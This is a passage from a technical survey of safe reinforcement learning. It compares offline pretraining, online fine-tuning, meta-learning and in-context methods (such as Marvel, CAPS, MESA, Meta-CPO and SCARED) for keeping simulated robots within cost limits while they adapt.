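Direct fine-tuning was too cautious in BallCircle and AntCircle but exceeded the limit in the other four tasks, reaching nine times the limit in HalfCheetah. The distorted cost critic explains the excess caution. The violations are consistent with a multiplier that is too low, though in CarRun the pretrained policy was already far over the limit.

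Marvel came close to its final return in BallCircle and CarCircle after about 20 updates, or 60 episodes. That is few for this kind of learning, but the agent was fine-tuned in the environment its offline data came from. A cost of 19 is close to the limit. If each violating step adds 1 to the cost, the ball in BallCircle spends almost a tenth of its time outside the permitted zone.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cost can spike when fine-tuning begins, so Marvel doesn't satisfy safe exploration. In CarRun and AntCircle, the pretrained policies had costs of 72 and 39, already over the limit before any fine-tuning, even though the environment hadn't changed. The published learning curves leave out these initial costs. With BEAR-Lag as the pretraining method, Marvel's cost in CarRun was still 60 after 300 episodes and was 19 after 1,500.

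They also compared the highest return each method had reached with the total cost of all its episodes so far. Marvel reached any given return with the lowest total cost. This comparison accounts for harm during learning, but the policy with the highest return may itself have been over the cost limit.

### What each part of Marvel contributes

Pre-alignment with the ordinary dual update took much longer to bring costs down. The adaptive controller without pre-alignment gave about the same result as direct fine-tuning. A PID controller with fixed gains kept the average cost near the limit, but individual readings swung well above it.

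Further tests in BallCircle varied the pre-alignment stage. The final return was 604 with both critics realigned, 511 without the logarithm term, 365 with only the reward critic realigned, and 64 with only the cost critic realigned. All four variants stayed within the cost limit. Replacing the pretrained critics with new ones trained during this stage gave a return of 1 and a cost of 51.

That last result appears to conflict with critic-free pretraining, where briefly trained new critics mostly matched or beat pretrained ones. This may be because Marvel's short pre-alignment doesn't give a new critic enough time to learn, or because critic-free pretraining did not account for cost. Pretrained critics can evidently hold useful information even when they rank actions poorly.

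Better critics also matter more than more data. When Chen and colleagues added the logs to SAC-Lag's replay buffer, its cost went far over the limit. Cal-QL with the adaptive controller performed reasonably, but worse than Marvel. Cost also exceeded the limit when they fine-tuned from critics trained to evaluate a copy of the behaviour policy, because the copy had learned the unsafe actions in the logs.

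### Keeping the pretrained policy as a guide

A learner can leave the pretrained policy unchanged and use it to guide a new one, whereas fine-tuning overwrites it. In jump-start reinforcement learning (JSRL), the pretrained policy controls the first part of each episode and the new policy controls the rest. The switch comes earlier as the new policy improves. Policy expansion (PEX) keeps both policies available throughout and uses the critics to help choose between their proposed actions at each step.

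A guide policy could limit the harm from early practice. Suppose it controls the first 180 steps of a 200-step episode and incurs a cost of 5. If each step has a cost of at most 1, the new policy can add no more than 20 in the last 20 steps. This protection shrinks as the handover moves earlier in the episode, so the new policy has to become safe at least as fast as it gains control.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, JSRL had a return of −8 and a cost of 138 after 300 episodes of BallCircle, and PEX had a return of 0 and a cost of 120. After 1,500 episodes, JSRL's cost had risen to 165. PEX achieved the highest final return within the cost limit in AntCircle, but only after 12,000 episodes. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to critics that had not been realigned.

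Both methods were designed for problems without a cost limit, and Chen and colleagues added the multiplier themselves. They left out Guided Online Distillation, a 2024 safety method that follows JSRL and uses a large transformer as its guide, because they thought the model's size would make the comparison unfair. The results are therefore weak evidence against guide policies in general.

*RBGA* (2026) applies the approach to robot hands. It schedules how long the guide stays in control and selects actions based on the remaining cost budget. It also analyses the cost of the combined policy, which is what matters for safe exploration.

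### Changing only the cost limit

The mildest change a deployed policy can face is a new cost limit in an otherwise unchanged environment, and a remaining budget is also key to handling it. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain that training with a multiplier handles this change badly because the multiplier settles at a value that suits one limit. Changing the limit can destabilise the multiplier, so each new limit requires retraining.

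The multiplier is also sensitive to errors in estimated cost. A critic that overestimates every return by 5 still ranks the best policy first, but if it overestimates every cost by 5, a policy with a true cost of 18 appears to exceed a limit of 20. Training then makes the policy more cautious than necessary. Underestimating costs makes it unsafe.

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) takes the desired outcome as an input. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict each logged action from the recent history and the return and cost remaining in that episode. An operator might then request a return of 300 with a cost of at most 20. If the agent earns 10 and incurs a cost of 3, the request becomes a return of 290 with a cost of at most 17. The operator can change the cost limit in the request without changing the network's weights.

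The requested return and cost can conflict. Suppose the operator asks for a return of 100 at a cost of 5, but no logged episode with a cost that low had a return above 60. To prepare for such requests, CDT copies the episode with a return of 60 into the training data and labels it as the correct response to a request for a return of 100 at a cost of 5. This trains the network to sacrifice return before safety.

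Liu and colleagues also propose measuring how hard a limit is for a given dataset by taking the highest return among logged episodes within the limit and subtracting the highest return among those over it. If the difference is large and positive, ordinary offline learning usually produces a safe policy because the behaviour with the highest return is already safe. If it is negative, pursuing reward pushes the policy over the limit. Tightening the limit moves episodes from the first group to the second, so the difference can shrink but not grow.

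Much of Marvel's improvement in BallCircle and CarCircle makes up for weak pretraining. Its CPQ-pretrained policies started with returns of 166 and 265, and reached 604 and 341 after 1,500 episodes of online fine-tuning. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, CDT reached returns of 522 and 329 from logged data alone, at a cost of 18 in both tasks. In CarRun, however, CDT's cost was 25 after offline training, and further training online reduced it only to 23.

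### Checking actions against the remaining budget

A network that imitates low-cost episodes may still choose a high-cost action. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a check to a similar transformer. At each step, the transformer proposes several actions with a predicted return for each, and a second network estimates their future cost. The agent discards any action whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget and takes the one with the highest predicted return among the rest. If none remain, it samples again.

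SaFormer needs no retraining for limits within the range of costs in the logs. For stricter limits, it fine-tunes online by aiming below the new limit. Suppose the cheapest logged episode cost 50 and the new limit is 40. The agent might aim for 36 and end up at 45. It then labels the episode with its actual cost, adds it to the dataset and retrains. The dataset now contains an example closer to the new limit, but the agent had to exceed that limit to obtain it. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with a limit on total motor torque, where exceeding the limit does little harm.

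Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS), the method of Chemingui and colleagues, does without a transformer. It trains one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost. The two share most of one network, which makes each of them less extreme. At every step, each policy proposes an action, and CAPS keeps those that satisfy

cost so far + Q_c(s, a) ≤ c

If both actions pass the check, the agent takes the one with the higher estimated reward. If only one passes, it takes that one, and if neither passes, it takes the one with the lower estimated cost. Q_c estimates the cost if the cautious policy takes over after the action, so the check tests whether the agent could still stay within the limit by switching to that policy. Suppose the limit is 20 and the agent has used 12. A bold action with an estimated cost of 10 fails the check, and a cautious one with an estimated cost of 3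 passes. If the limit rises to 25, both pass and the agent can take the bold one.

Chemingui and colleagues prove that the expected cost of an episode exceeds the limit by at most Tε, provided that some policy can meet the limit and the cost critic is exact. T is the number of steps, and ε is the most that chance can change the lowest achievable future cost after a single action. If actions have predictable results, ε is zero and the expected cost stays within the limit. With 200 steps and an ε of 0.1, the expected cost could reach 40 when the limit is 20.

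When results are averaged over three limits per task, CAPS met the limits on 34 of the 38 DSRL tasks and CDT met them on 19. The next table shows how many tasks each method completed safely at individual limits. The first number in each pair is the limit for the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks (hazards and speed limits), and the second is the limit for the other tasks.

| Cost limit | CAPS | CDT |
|---|---|---|
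| 10 / 5 | 18 | 11 |
| 20 / 10 | 28 | 16 |
| 40 / 20 | 33 | 20 |
| 80 / 40 | 33 | 25 |

Switching limits without retraining works well for loose limits but fails on more than half the tasks at the strictest limit. CAPS was safer than CDT but earned less reward. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, its average normalised reward was 0.36, compared with 0.54 for CDT, although CDT earned much of that while over the limit.

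Chemingui and colleagues also tried re-evaluating the two policies with fitted Q-evaluation, the technique behind Marvel's pre-alignment. The new cost estimates often exceeded the limit, and the agent became too cautious. Marvel's critics mostly have to rank actions correctly, because its controller sets λ from measured costs, whereas CAPS compares an estimate directly with the budget, so the estimate's size must also be accurate.

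### Successors to these methods

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a shortage of data in cost-conditioned training. When an operator requests a cost of 20, the network relies mainly on what it learned from the few logged episodes that cost about 20. The method discards episodes over the limit and adds the unused budget to the cost labels of the others. With a limit of 20, an episode that cost 4 has 16 added to its label at every step, so its label also starts at 20 and the episode can be used to train the network for that request. Both steps depend on the limit, so changing it requires relabelling the data and training again.

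*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the ability to switch. It finds that requesting a high return and a low cost is unreliable when few logged episodes have both, and adds a Lagrangian-style cost penalty to the training objective.

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines CDT's requests with critics. Its method, QPT, trains the transformer to imitate the logs while raising estimated reward and lowering estimated cost. In use, QPT generates actions for several requests and applies a budget check like SaFormer's. With a cost limit of 10, QPT was safe on all 38 DSRL tasks, while CAPS was safe on 25. When Hu and colleagues varied the limit on five tasks without retraining, QPT generally had lower costs than CDT, which earned more reward on two of them by exceeding the limit.

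The perfect score may overstate how safe QPT is. For each task, Hu and colleagues chose the configuration with the highest reward among those whose evaluated cost was within the limit. This requires test episodes, which a purely offline learner could not run, and it favours policies that were safe by luck. On 13 tasks, QPT's average cost was within 10% of the limit.

Behavioural cloning on only the logged episodes that met the limit is a much simpler method and was almost as safe. It stayed within the limit on 37 of the 38 tasks. Its average normalised reward was lower than QPT's, at 0.36 against 0.42 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 0.36 against 0.71 on the driving tasks. It also has to be retrained for every new limit.

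Two other methods train for a fixed limit without searching for an exact multiplier. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the learner a short list of possible values for the multiplier, λ. Every few updates, a bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which option to choose, picks a value, and the policy trains on the resulting mixture of reward and cost. Two values were enough to compete with the best earlier methods, including at small cost limits, and the benefit of adding more levelled off after five.

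Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, remove the multiplier. Their method, FOCAL, estimates whether the agent could still avoid every future violation from each logged state. Training moves the policy towards higher reward in states where it could, and towards smaller violations in the rest, so no training example requires a trade-off between the two goals. FOCAL met the cost limits on every DSRL task tested. Without a multiplier, a later fine-tuning stage might avoid the mismatch seen in SAC-Lag, but Keswani and colleagues trained only on logs, and an online algorithm with its own multiplier would reintroduce the mismatch.

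## Simulation experiments that meta-learn and then update weights in a changed environment

All the fine-tuning in the previous section took place in the environment that had produced the logs. If the environment changes, those logs contain little information about the new one. For example, a legged robot whose knee motor has just failed has no recordings of itself walking on the remaining joints. But its operator may have recordings of other robots with other failures. Meta-learning can train a network on those recordings so that a little data from the newly damaged robot is enough to adapt the network to it.

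The theorems about families of tasks covered similar situations, but many apply only to problems small enough to list every state. The experiments in this section use neural networks and simulated robots, and mostly measure violations instead of proving limits on them.

### Training for the result of an update

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017, looks for starting weights that become good after a small update. Write L_i(θ) for the loss on task i of a network with weights θ. At the inner level, the network takes a gradient step on one task:

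θ_i′ = θ − α · ∇L_i(θ)

At the outer level, training chooses the starting weights that give the lowest average loss after that step:

min over θ of E[L_i(θ_i′)]

In an invented example, a network has a single weight θ and two tasks. The loss is θ² on the first task and 4(θ − 10)² on the second, and the inner step size α is 0.1. Ordinary pooled training minimises the average loss without any inner update. It settles at θ = 8, nearer the second task's optimum of 10, because that task's loss weights squared error four times as heavily.

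Starting from θ = 8, one inner step of MAML moves the weight to 6.4 on the first task and to 9.6 on the second. The losses are then 41 and 0.6, so almost all the remaining loss comes from the first task. The outer step, with a step size of 0.1, therefore moves the starting weight from 8 to 7.52, towards the first task's ideal value of 0. Further outer steps bring it to 2, where it stays.

| Starting weight | Average loss before the inner step | Average loss after it |
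|---|---|---|
| 8 (pooled training) | 40 | 20.8 |
| 2 (MAML) | 130 | 6.4 |

MAML can start far from the second task's ideal value because the loss there is steep, and one step covers most of the distance. Its loss is more than three times that of pooled training before the step, but less than a third of it afterward.

MAML's objective doesn't account for how the starting policy behaves, which is a problem for safe adaptation because a learner usually has to run that policy to collect the data for its first update. One remedy is to include safety constraints in the meta-training. *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement* (2024) does this with a method called C-MAML, and reports safer starting weights in simulated tasks with mobile robots. Another remedy is to meta-learn a critic instead of a policy, because a critic can learn from existing recordings before the agent acts.

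### CARL and Recovery RL

Two earlier methods laid the groundwork for meta-learned critics. One of them, CARL (Jesse Zhang, Brian Cheung and others, 2020), adapts cautiously to unknown dynamics. The agent first practises in several source environments, where accidents are acceptable, and learns a model of the dynamics and a function that recognises unsafe states. In the new environment, it plans with the model and lowers the reward of plans predicted to end in an unsafe state. It also accounts for the model's uncertainty, which makes it more careful where the new dynamics are unclear.

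Recovery RL, from 2021, needs no planner and divides the work between two policies. A task policy pursues reward, and a recovery policy tries only to get back to safety. A safety critic decides which of them acts. Its estimate for action a in state s should satisfy

Q_risk(s, a) = v + (1 − v) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

where v is 1 if the state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and γ_risk discounts violations that lie further ahead. The agent carries out the task policy's action if its estimated risk is at or below a threshold. Otherwise the recovery policy takes over for that step. This makes Recovery RL a safety filter with a learned replacement action.

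The discount and the threshold determine how far ahead the filter works. A common setting in later experiments was a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.1. A violation that is certain to occur in k steps then has an estimate of 0.8^k, which is 0.107 at ten steps and 0.086 at 11. Even with a perfect critic, the filter would therefore hand over control at most ten steps before a certain accident, which is too late for a robot with so much momentum that it needs 20 steps to stop. The filter would also allow an action with a 12% chance of an immediate violation and no later risk, because 0.8 × 0.12 is just under 0.1.

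Recovery RL can train its safety critic on recorded data before the agent acts, but the data must come from the environment where the agent will work. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement by combining Recovery RL with MAML.

### A safety critic learned from many environments

MESA starts with logs from several environments that have different dynamics. It assumes the same states are unsafe in all of them. For example, for walking robots with a failed joint, hitting the ground with the head is always a violation, but the movements that lead to it depend on which joint has failed. MESA trains the safety critic on these logs with MAML, so a gradient step on data from one environment improves its predictions there.

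The learner then receives a much smaller dataset from the new environment. It adapts the critic with 500 gradient steps on this data (100 in the simplest tasks) and also uses the data to train a recovery policy. Meta-training optimised the critic for the result of a single step, so there is no theoretical reason to expect the meta-trained critic to be the best starting point for 500 steps, though it may still be a good one.

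Finally, the agent acts in the new environment under Recovery RL, and the critic and recovery policy continue to learn from its experience. MESA pretrains the agent's knowledge of danger, but the task policy starts untrained and learns by trial and error. The same critic can therefore be used for tasks that nobody had in mind when the logs were made. The agent also continues to interact with the new environment after the small dataset has been collected.

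The critic's first estimates are pessimistic by design. They reflect the unsafe policies that produced the logs, and should fall as the agent's own policy improves. Luo and colleagues attribute the pessimism to logs that consist largely of violations, but by their own counts, violations make up 3.5% to 28% of the training transitions, depending on the task.

### Five simulated tasks

The experiments covered two navigation tasks, in which a point must reach a goal without touching the walls, and three tasks with simulated machines. In all five tasks, the agent can't directly observe what has changed.

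| Task | What changes | Each training log (violations) | New environment's dataset (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | How actions move the point | 10,000 (680) | 100 (15) |
| Navigation 2 | How actions move the point | 10,000 (1,200) | 200 (36) |
| Cartpole-Length | Length of a pole balanced on a cart | 20,000 (4,500) | 1,000 (200) |
| HalfCheetah-Disabled | Which joint of a two-legged runner has no power | 400,000 (14,000) | 40,000 (2,400) |
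| Ant-Disabled | Which joint of a four-legged walker has no power | 400,000 (113,000) | 40,000 (11,200) |

The sizes are numbers of transitions. Each navigation task had 20 to 25 training logs, the pole task had 20, HalfCheetah had four and Ant had three. Only the pole task had a new environment clearly outside the training range. The training poles were between 0.4 and 0.8 units long, and the test pole was 1 unit long.

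Luo and colleagues compared MESA with an agent that ignored constraints, two versions of CARL, and Recovery RL using a critic trained only on the new environment's dataset. A fifth comparison tests the value of meta-learning most directly. For it, they trained a critic on all the training logs pooled, then adapted it to the new environment with the same number of gradient steps as MESA. They ran each method with five random seeds.

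MESA had the clearest advantage with both legged robots. In the best case, it roughly halved constraint violations while learning the task about as well as the strongest alternative. It did about as well as the other methods on the pole task, and violated constraints slightly less often than the pooled critic in the navigation tasks.

A plausible explanation for the difference between the tasks is that changing the dynamics barely changes which behaviour is safe in the navigation tasks, especially the second. A wall is dangerous to approach however the point moves, so one critic can serve every environment. By contrast, a walking robot with a dead front joint needs a different gait from one with a dead rear joint. If a lunge is safe for one and makes the other fall, a pooled critic trained equally on both learns a risk of about 50%, which is wrong for each. MAML instead trains weights that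 a few updates can move towards the correct risk for either robot. In an illustration with a maze whose gaps shifted between versions, MESA's critic learned where the new gaps were in far fewer gradient steps than the pooled critic.

CARL's results show why constraint violations need to be read alongside task performance. CARL had the best results in the first navigation task but made little progress in the second. With the legged robots, both versions of CARL mostly respected the constraints because they hardly moved. Luo and colleagues attribute this lack of movement to CARL's planner.

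Another experiment tested robots with partial failures, in which some joints kept between 50% and 95% of their normal strength. The training logs contained only total failures, in which joints had no power. MESA again had fewer violations than the pooled critic and performed the task better. This is evidence that the critic can handle failures it was not trained on, but partial failures are milder than the total failures in the logs, and the result may not extend to more severe damage.

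### The violations inside the few shots

MESA needs examples of danger from the new environment as well as from the old ones. For HalfCheetah, the adaptation dataset of 40,000 transitions corresponds to 40 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the robot's head is on the ground in 2,400 of those steps. A random policy collected the data, and episodes continued after a violation. This does no damage in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to keep moving randomly after falling and still be able to walk afterwards.

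Luo and colleagues shrank this dataset to test how much data MESA needs. Performance hardly changed with a quarter of the data, or ten episodes. With an eighth or less, the critic had too little information about the new environment, and performance fell. Ten episodes is few by the standards of this field, but at the same rate of violations they would contain about 600 violating steps.

The published violation counts start only when the agent begins learning its task, so they leave out the accidents in the adaptation data. The comparison with the pooled critic is still fair because both methods had the same data, but a robot's owner would have to count the violations from both stages. The two totals are not directly comparable, because each episode in the final stage ends at the first violation, whereas a single bad fall in the adaptation data can contribute dozens of violating steps. Still,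 it is quite possible that collecting the data does more harm than the safety critic later prevents.

Luo and colleagues suggest that such data might come from accident logs, which operators may have from earlier deployments of the robot. This is convincing for the training environments but less so for the new one, since a robot that lost power to a joint this morning has no accident history in that condition. Using only safe data would not solve the problem either, because the critic needs examples of violations.

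A safer experiment would use the meta-learned critic to supervise the collection of its own adaptation data from the first step in the new environment. The critic's early pessimism might make this possible, but MESA doesn't test the idea because it collects that data randomly.

### Trials that don't resemble the logs

Offline meta-reinforcement learning has a further difficulty when the learner collects its own adaptation data through a series of cautious trials. *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this difficulty as a shift in transitions and rewards between the offline logs and the learner's trials. The shift arises because each log usually comes from a policy that already knew its task, while the learner runs its trials without knowing which task it has.

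The simplest example has as many actions as tasks, and each task rewards a different action. Suppose there are ten of each. An expert who always chose the right action recorded each task's log, so every logged action earned a reward of 1. A learner that trusts the combined logs therefore expects every action to succeed in a new task, for a total reward of 10 over ten trials. In fact, a first guess succeeds only one time in ten, and even the best strategy, trying each action in turn and then repeating the one that works, earns 5.5 on average.

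The failed trials can also disrupt adaptation. Many offline meta-learners use a context encoder, a network that estimates the current task from recent experience. If every logged episode succeeded, the encoder has never been trained on a failure, so its estimate after one can be arbitrary. Methods that update weights have the same problem, because a gradient step on unfamiliar data can change the network in unhelpful ways.

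How well few-shot adaptation appears to work can depend largely on who supplied the adaptation data. In Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the difference was large for MACAW, an offline relative of MAML. It reached an average score of 0.68, where 1 is the expert's return, when it adapted with recordings from an expert in the new task. It reached 0.18 when it had only its own trials to learn from.

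### Filtering the trials

Wang and colleagues respond by discarding trials that don't resemble the logs. Their method, IDAQ, updates its estimate of the task without changing the policy's weights, but the filtering also applies to methods that do change them.

IDAQ starts with several trials. Before each one, it samples a task from its current distribution over possible tasks and acts as if that were the true task. It scores each trial by how unfamiliar it looks and sets a threshold that keeps only the most familiar fraction. The encoder updates the distribution using only those trials. IDAQ then continues in the same way, adding a new trial to the evidence only if its score is within the threshold.

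Training a group of models on the logs and measuring how much their predictions disagree is one way to score unfamiliarity, but it fails in the ten-action example. All the models have learned that every action earns a reward of 1, so they agree even though they are wrong nine times out of ten. Measuring prediction error works better there, but in more complex tasks a threshold that separated familiar trials from unfamiliar ones was hard to find.

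The score that worked best was the negative of the average return. A policy trained on competent logs tends to do badly in unfamiliar situations, so a trial with a high return was probably familiar. In a task that required pushing an object, filtering by return gave a result of 0.55, compared with 0.31 for prediction error, 0.13 for disagreement and 0.34 for no filter. Over all 50 Meta-World task families, IDAQ averaged 0.73, compared with 0.53 for FOCAL, the method it builds on. IDAQ matched or beat the methods that had expert recordings in 33 of the families. However, the filter depends on good logs, because a low return is no longer a sign of an unfamiliar trial if the logs come from random behaviour.

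None of the Meta-World results account for safety, and the filter raises two concerns when a constraint matters. The first comes from the trials themselves, because the arm acts on a random hypothesis as if it were true. If only one of ten equally likely routes past an obstacle is clear, and failed trials don't change the arm's beliefs, it may try the same blocked route more than once and will fail nine times on average before finding the clear one. Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that tries a path, finds a stone in the way and fails, but in their setting the only loss is an episode without reward.

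Filtering trials by return can also discard useful evidence about safety. Suppose the cost limit is 20. A fast trial earns a return of 100 at a cost of 40, and a careful one earns 70 at a cost of 5. Filtering by return keeps the fast trial, even though it exceeds the limit, and may discard the careful one. It can also discard a collision, even though that was the most informative event.

### Recognising tasks by their costs

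*Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) extended this line of work to tasks with costs. Its method, COSTA, first trains a generative network and a cost model for each training task. It then trains a context encoder on the offline data, followed by a single policy for all the tasks. Finally, it adapts to a task through online trials.

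The separate cost models address an ambiguity in offline data. If one task's log contains only movements to the left and another's contains only movements to the right, an encoder can tell the tasks apart by direction alone, without learning that their hazards differ. Direction no longer identifies the task once the learner starts exploring both ways. With a cost model for each task, the learner can estimate the cost of the same movement in both tasks and use the difference to train the encoder to recognize their hazards.

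The COSTA experiments use simulated robots that must run in a given direction or at a given speed under a safety constraint. Most environments have three training tasks and one has two, compared with 40 in each of Wang and colleagues' families. Some tests use tasks not included in training. The offline data come from agents that learned each training task online with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm that tries to respect a cost limit at every update. These data contain fewer accidents than random data, but the agents still had to learn the hazards by acting.

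Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, object that this approach needs online interaction to adapt and makes inefficient use of samples. Their alternative replaces trials with a few safe demonstrations. During training, the learner prepares a set of policies that place different weights on reward and cost. At deployment, it receives a handful of recorded transitions from someone who behaves as required, and works out which weights ω would explain them. Leaving out constants, the score for each possible ω is

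log P(ω) + Σ [ log π_ω(a|s) − δ · e_ω(s, a)² ]

The sum runs over the demonstrated transitions. The first term is high if the policy trained for ω would probably have chosen the same actions. The second penalizes transitions that violate the critic's consistency condition, where e_ω is the size of the error and δ is its weight. If a demonstrator slows down near every hazard, policies that put little weight on cost would rarely choose those actions, so the estimate moves towards a heavier weight on cost. Lin and colleagues then shift the estimate further in the safe direction to allow for error.

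The method doesn't require anyone to state the cost limit, and the learner causes no accidents while it adapts. But it can only choose among policies it has already prepared. It suits a change in how much risk is acceptable, where the old data remain accurate. It helps much less with a worn joint or an unfamiliar obstacle. It also assumes somebody can already perform the task safely under the new conditions.

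### Meta-learning through a constrained update

In MESA, the inner update improves a critic. Cho and Sun meta-learn the policy itself, and make every update respect the cost limit. Their method, Meta-CPO, uses CPO at both levels of MAML. Each CPO update looks for a change Δ in the weights that solves

maximise g · Δ subject to ½ · ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ and (C(π) − c) + a · Δ ≤ 0

Here g and a are the gradients of reward and cost. The first constraint keeps the new policy close to the old one, with H measuring how strongly each weight affects the policy's behaviour. The second requires the new policy's predicted cost to be within the limit c. The prediction assumes that cost changes linearly with the weights, which is reasonable for small steps.

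Suppose there is only one weight, the current cost is 8, and the cost limit is 10. Raising the weight by 1 would increase the reward and add 4 to the cost. The largest step allowed is 1, but the cost limit reduces it to 0.5, since that step adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the cost and brings it to 10.

MAML requires the derivative of this update with respect to the starting weights. An ordinary gradient step has a formula that is easy to differentiate, but a CPO step is the solution to an optimisation problem. Cho and Sun use differentiable convex optimisation, which differentiates the conditions that any solution must satisfy. In the example, a starting cost of 8.1 instead of 8 would leave a budget of 1.9 and reduce the step from 0.5 to 0.475. The outer level can use this derivative to move the starting weights towards policies that leave more room for improvement.

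CPO can't always satisfy the cost limit immediately. Suppose the limit drops from 10 to 5 when the policy's cost is 8, and the largest step allowed is 0.5. No step that small brings the cost down to 5, so CPO's update lowers the cost as much as possible without regard to reward. The next policy has a cost of 6 and the one after it has a cost of 5, so the first two policies exceed the new limit. Meta-learning can shorten this period by finding a starting policy whose cost falls quickly, but it can't remove the violation if the starting policy is already over the limit.

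### Meta-CPO's experiments

Cho and Sun tested the method in three simulated environments. In two of them, a robot earns reward for running in a circle while staying between walls, and one of these also contains hazards. In the third, the robot has to press the right button without touching the wrong ones or entering a hazard. Meta-training took place online, without logged data, so the agent was free to violate constraints while it trained. Each iteration used five tasks, with five updates on each.

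The test tasks were harder than the training tasks. The car trained with 3 to 7 hazards and was tested with 7 to 12. The robot in the button task trained with 3 to 6 buttons and 3 to 6 hazards, and was tested with 6 to 10 of each. In the car task, Cho and Sun also halved the cost limit from 10 to 5 for testing.

They report that Meta-CPO learned the new tasks quickly and stayed within the limits, including the halved one. Plain CPO was unstable on the test tasks. TRPO, which is similar to CPO without the cost constraint, earned high returns but had large violations. These comparisons suggest that meta-learning and the constraint both contribute to Meta-CPO's results.

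The evidence about violations during adaptation is limited. Cho and Sun plot cost, averaged over three random seeds, against training iterations. The average can stay below the limit even if one seed exceeds it, and the curves don't show how many episodes or tasks broke the limit. Each iteration is an update that uses several episodes, so the curves also don't directly show how many trials the adaptation took in the new environment.

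The implementation also differs from the theory. Differentiating through CPO takes so much computation that the policy network had only two hidden layers, with 32 and 16 units. For the button task, it had about 2,500 weights, far fewer than a policy that uses camera images would need. Cho and Sun also replaced H with a plain distance between weights, which treats every weight as equally important. They acknowledge that this can undermine the guarantee of steady improvement and take several small steps per task to compensate. The outer constraint also limits only the average cost over the sampled tasks.

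### Additions in 2025 and 2026

Xu and Zhu's later meta-training algorithm reduces computation by using a closed-form update, which avoids second derivatives.

Other work tries to prevent unsafe actions during adaptation before the policy has learned to avoid them. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* applies a mask to the learned policy that makes unsafe actions very unlikely. The mask is active from the first trial, so it also covers the starting policy, which MAML's objective does not account for. This method requires identifying the unsafe actions in the new environment, and a mask based on the old dynamics may miss some of them.

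Work on offline meta-reinforcement learning still concentrates on recognising tasks. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (2026) gives the agent a limited dataset from each test task, uses it to infer the task, and measures the return of the resulting policy. Its objective contains only reward, so a dataset with many collisions is as good as one with none if both identify the task equally well.

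## Simulation experiments that adapt through context with fixed weights

A policy can also adapt with fixed weights if it receives its own history as input, an approach called in-context reinforcement learning. The policy is a sequence model, usually a transformer, that chooses each action from π(a | s, H), where s is the current state and H is the record of all earlier episodes in this environment plus the current one so far. If a robot bumps into an obstacle it can't see, the place and cost of the collision become part of H, so a well-trained policy can steer around that spot in the next episode.

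The robot runs the network without having to train it, which suits robots with little onboard computing power. Moeini and colleagues add that fine-tuning can need careful calibration and may erase earlier skills. The agent's behaviour still changes while the weights stay fixed, because H grows with every step. The agent in effect follows a new policy in each episode, and safe exploration still requires all of these policies to be feasible.

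### Two ways to pretrain

Algorithm distillation, which Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a transformer by imitation to make use of its history. Researchers run a reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and save every episode as the algorithm improves. The transformer then learns to predict each logged action a from the current state s and the preceding history H by minimising −log π(a | s, H). If a learner needed 50 episodes to master a task, its actions in episode 30 depend on what it learned in the first 29. To predict those actions well, the transformer has to pick up how the learner improved, and it may then improve in a similar way on a new task.

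The network trains offline, but it also learns to copy the accidents in the learning histories. Each history begins with an untrained agent that hasn't discovered the hazards, so a network that copied it perfectly would have similar accidents in its own first episodes.

Reinforcement pretraining trains a network on many tasks without logs, using the network's history as input, to increase its total return over a series of episodes. The network can therefore find ways of exploring that no existing algorithm uses. However, it learns online, so it makes mistakes in the training environments, which in practice have to be simulations. These methods are offline only in the broad sense that includes everything before deployment.

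### A cost limit on every episode

SCARED, Moeini and colleagues' method, combines reinforcement pretraining with a cost limit. It looks for weights that

maximise E[R₁ + … + R_K] subject to E[C_k] ≤ c for every episode k

R_k and C_k are the return and cost of the k-th episode in a new environment. The constraint includes the first episode, when H is empty, so it is the safe exploration requirement applied to expected cost.

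The standard approach would give each episode its own Lagrange multiplier. This fixes the number of episodes in advance, and the multipliers for later episodes may get fewer updates, which makes training unstable. A single multiplier on the total cost would avoid both problems but let low-cost episodes make up for high-cost ones. For example, if the limit is 5 per episode and three episodes have costs of 9, 4 and 2, their average meets the limit even though the first episode was far over it.

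SCARED uses one multiplier but counts only the excess in each episode. The policy maximises

E[R₁ + … + R_K] − λ · Σ max(0, E[C_k] − c)

and the worst episode determines how λ changes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · max_k (E[C_k] − c))

In the example, the penalty is 4λ, all from the first episode, and λ rises by 4η. The value of λ falls only when every episode is below the limit.

SCARED's policy, like the Constrained Decision Transformer, receives its remaining budget, which resets to c at the start of each episode. Pretraining covers many budgets, so an operator can choose a new one at deployment. The policy doesn't take a target return as input, so the operator can't request an impossible combination of return and cost.

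Moeini and colleagues prove that the fixed points of this procedure, where neither the policy nor λ changes, correspond to the optimal solutions of the constrained problem. The proof assumes that a feasible optimal policy exists and that the ordinary Lagrangian problem has the same solution. The procedure works because, as in ordinary Lagrangian relaxation, a large enough λ makes the penalty for breaking the limit outweigh any reward gained by breaking it.

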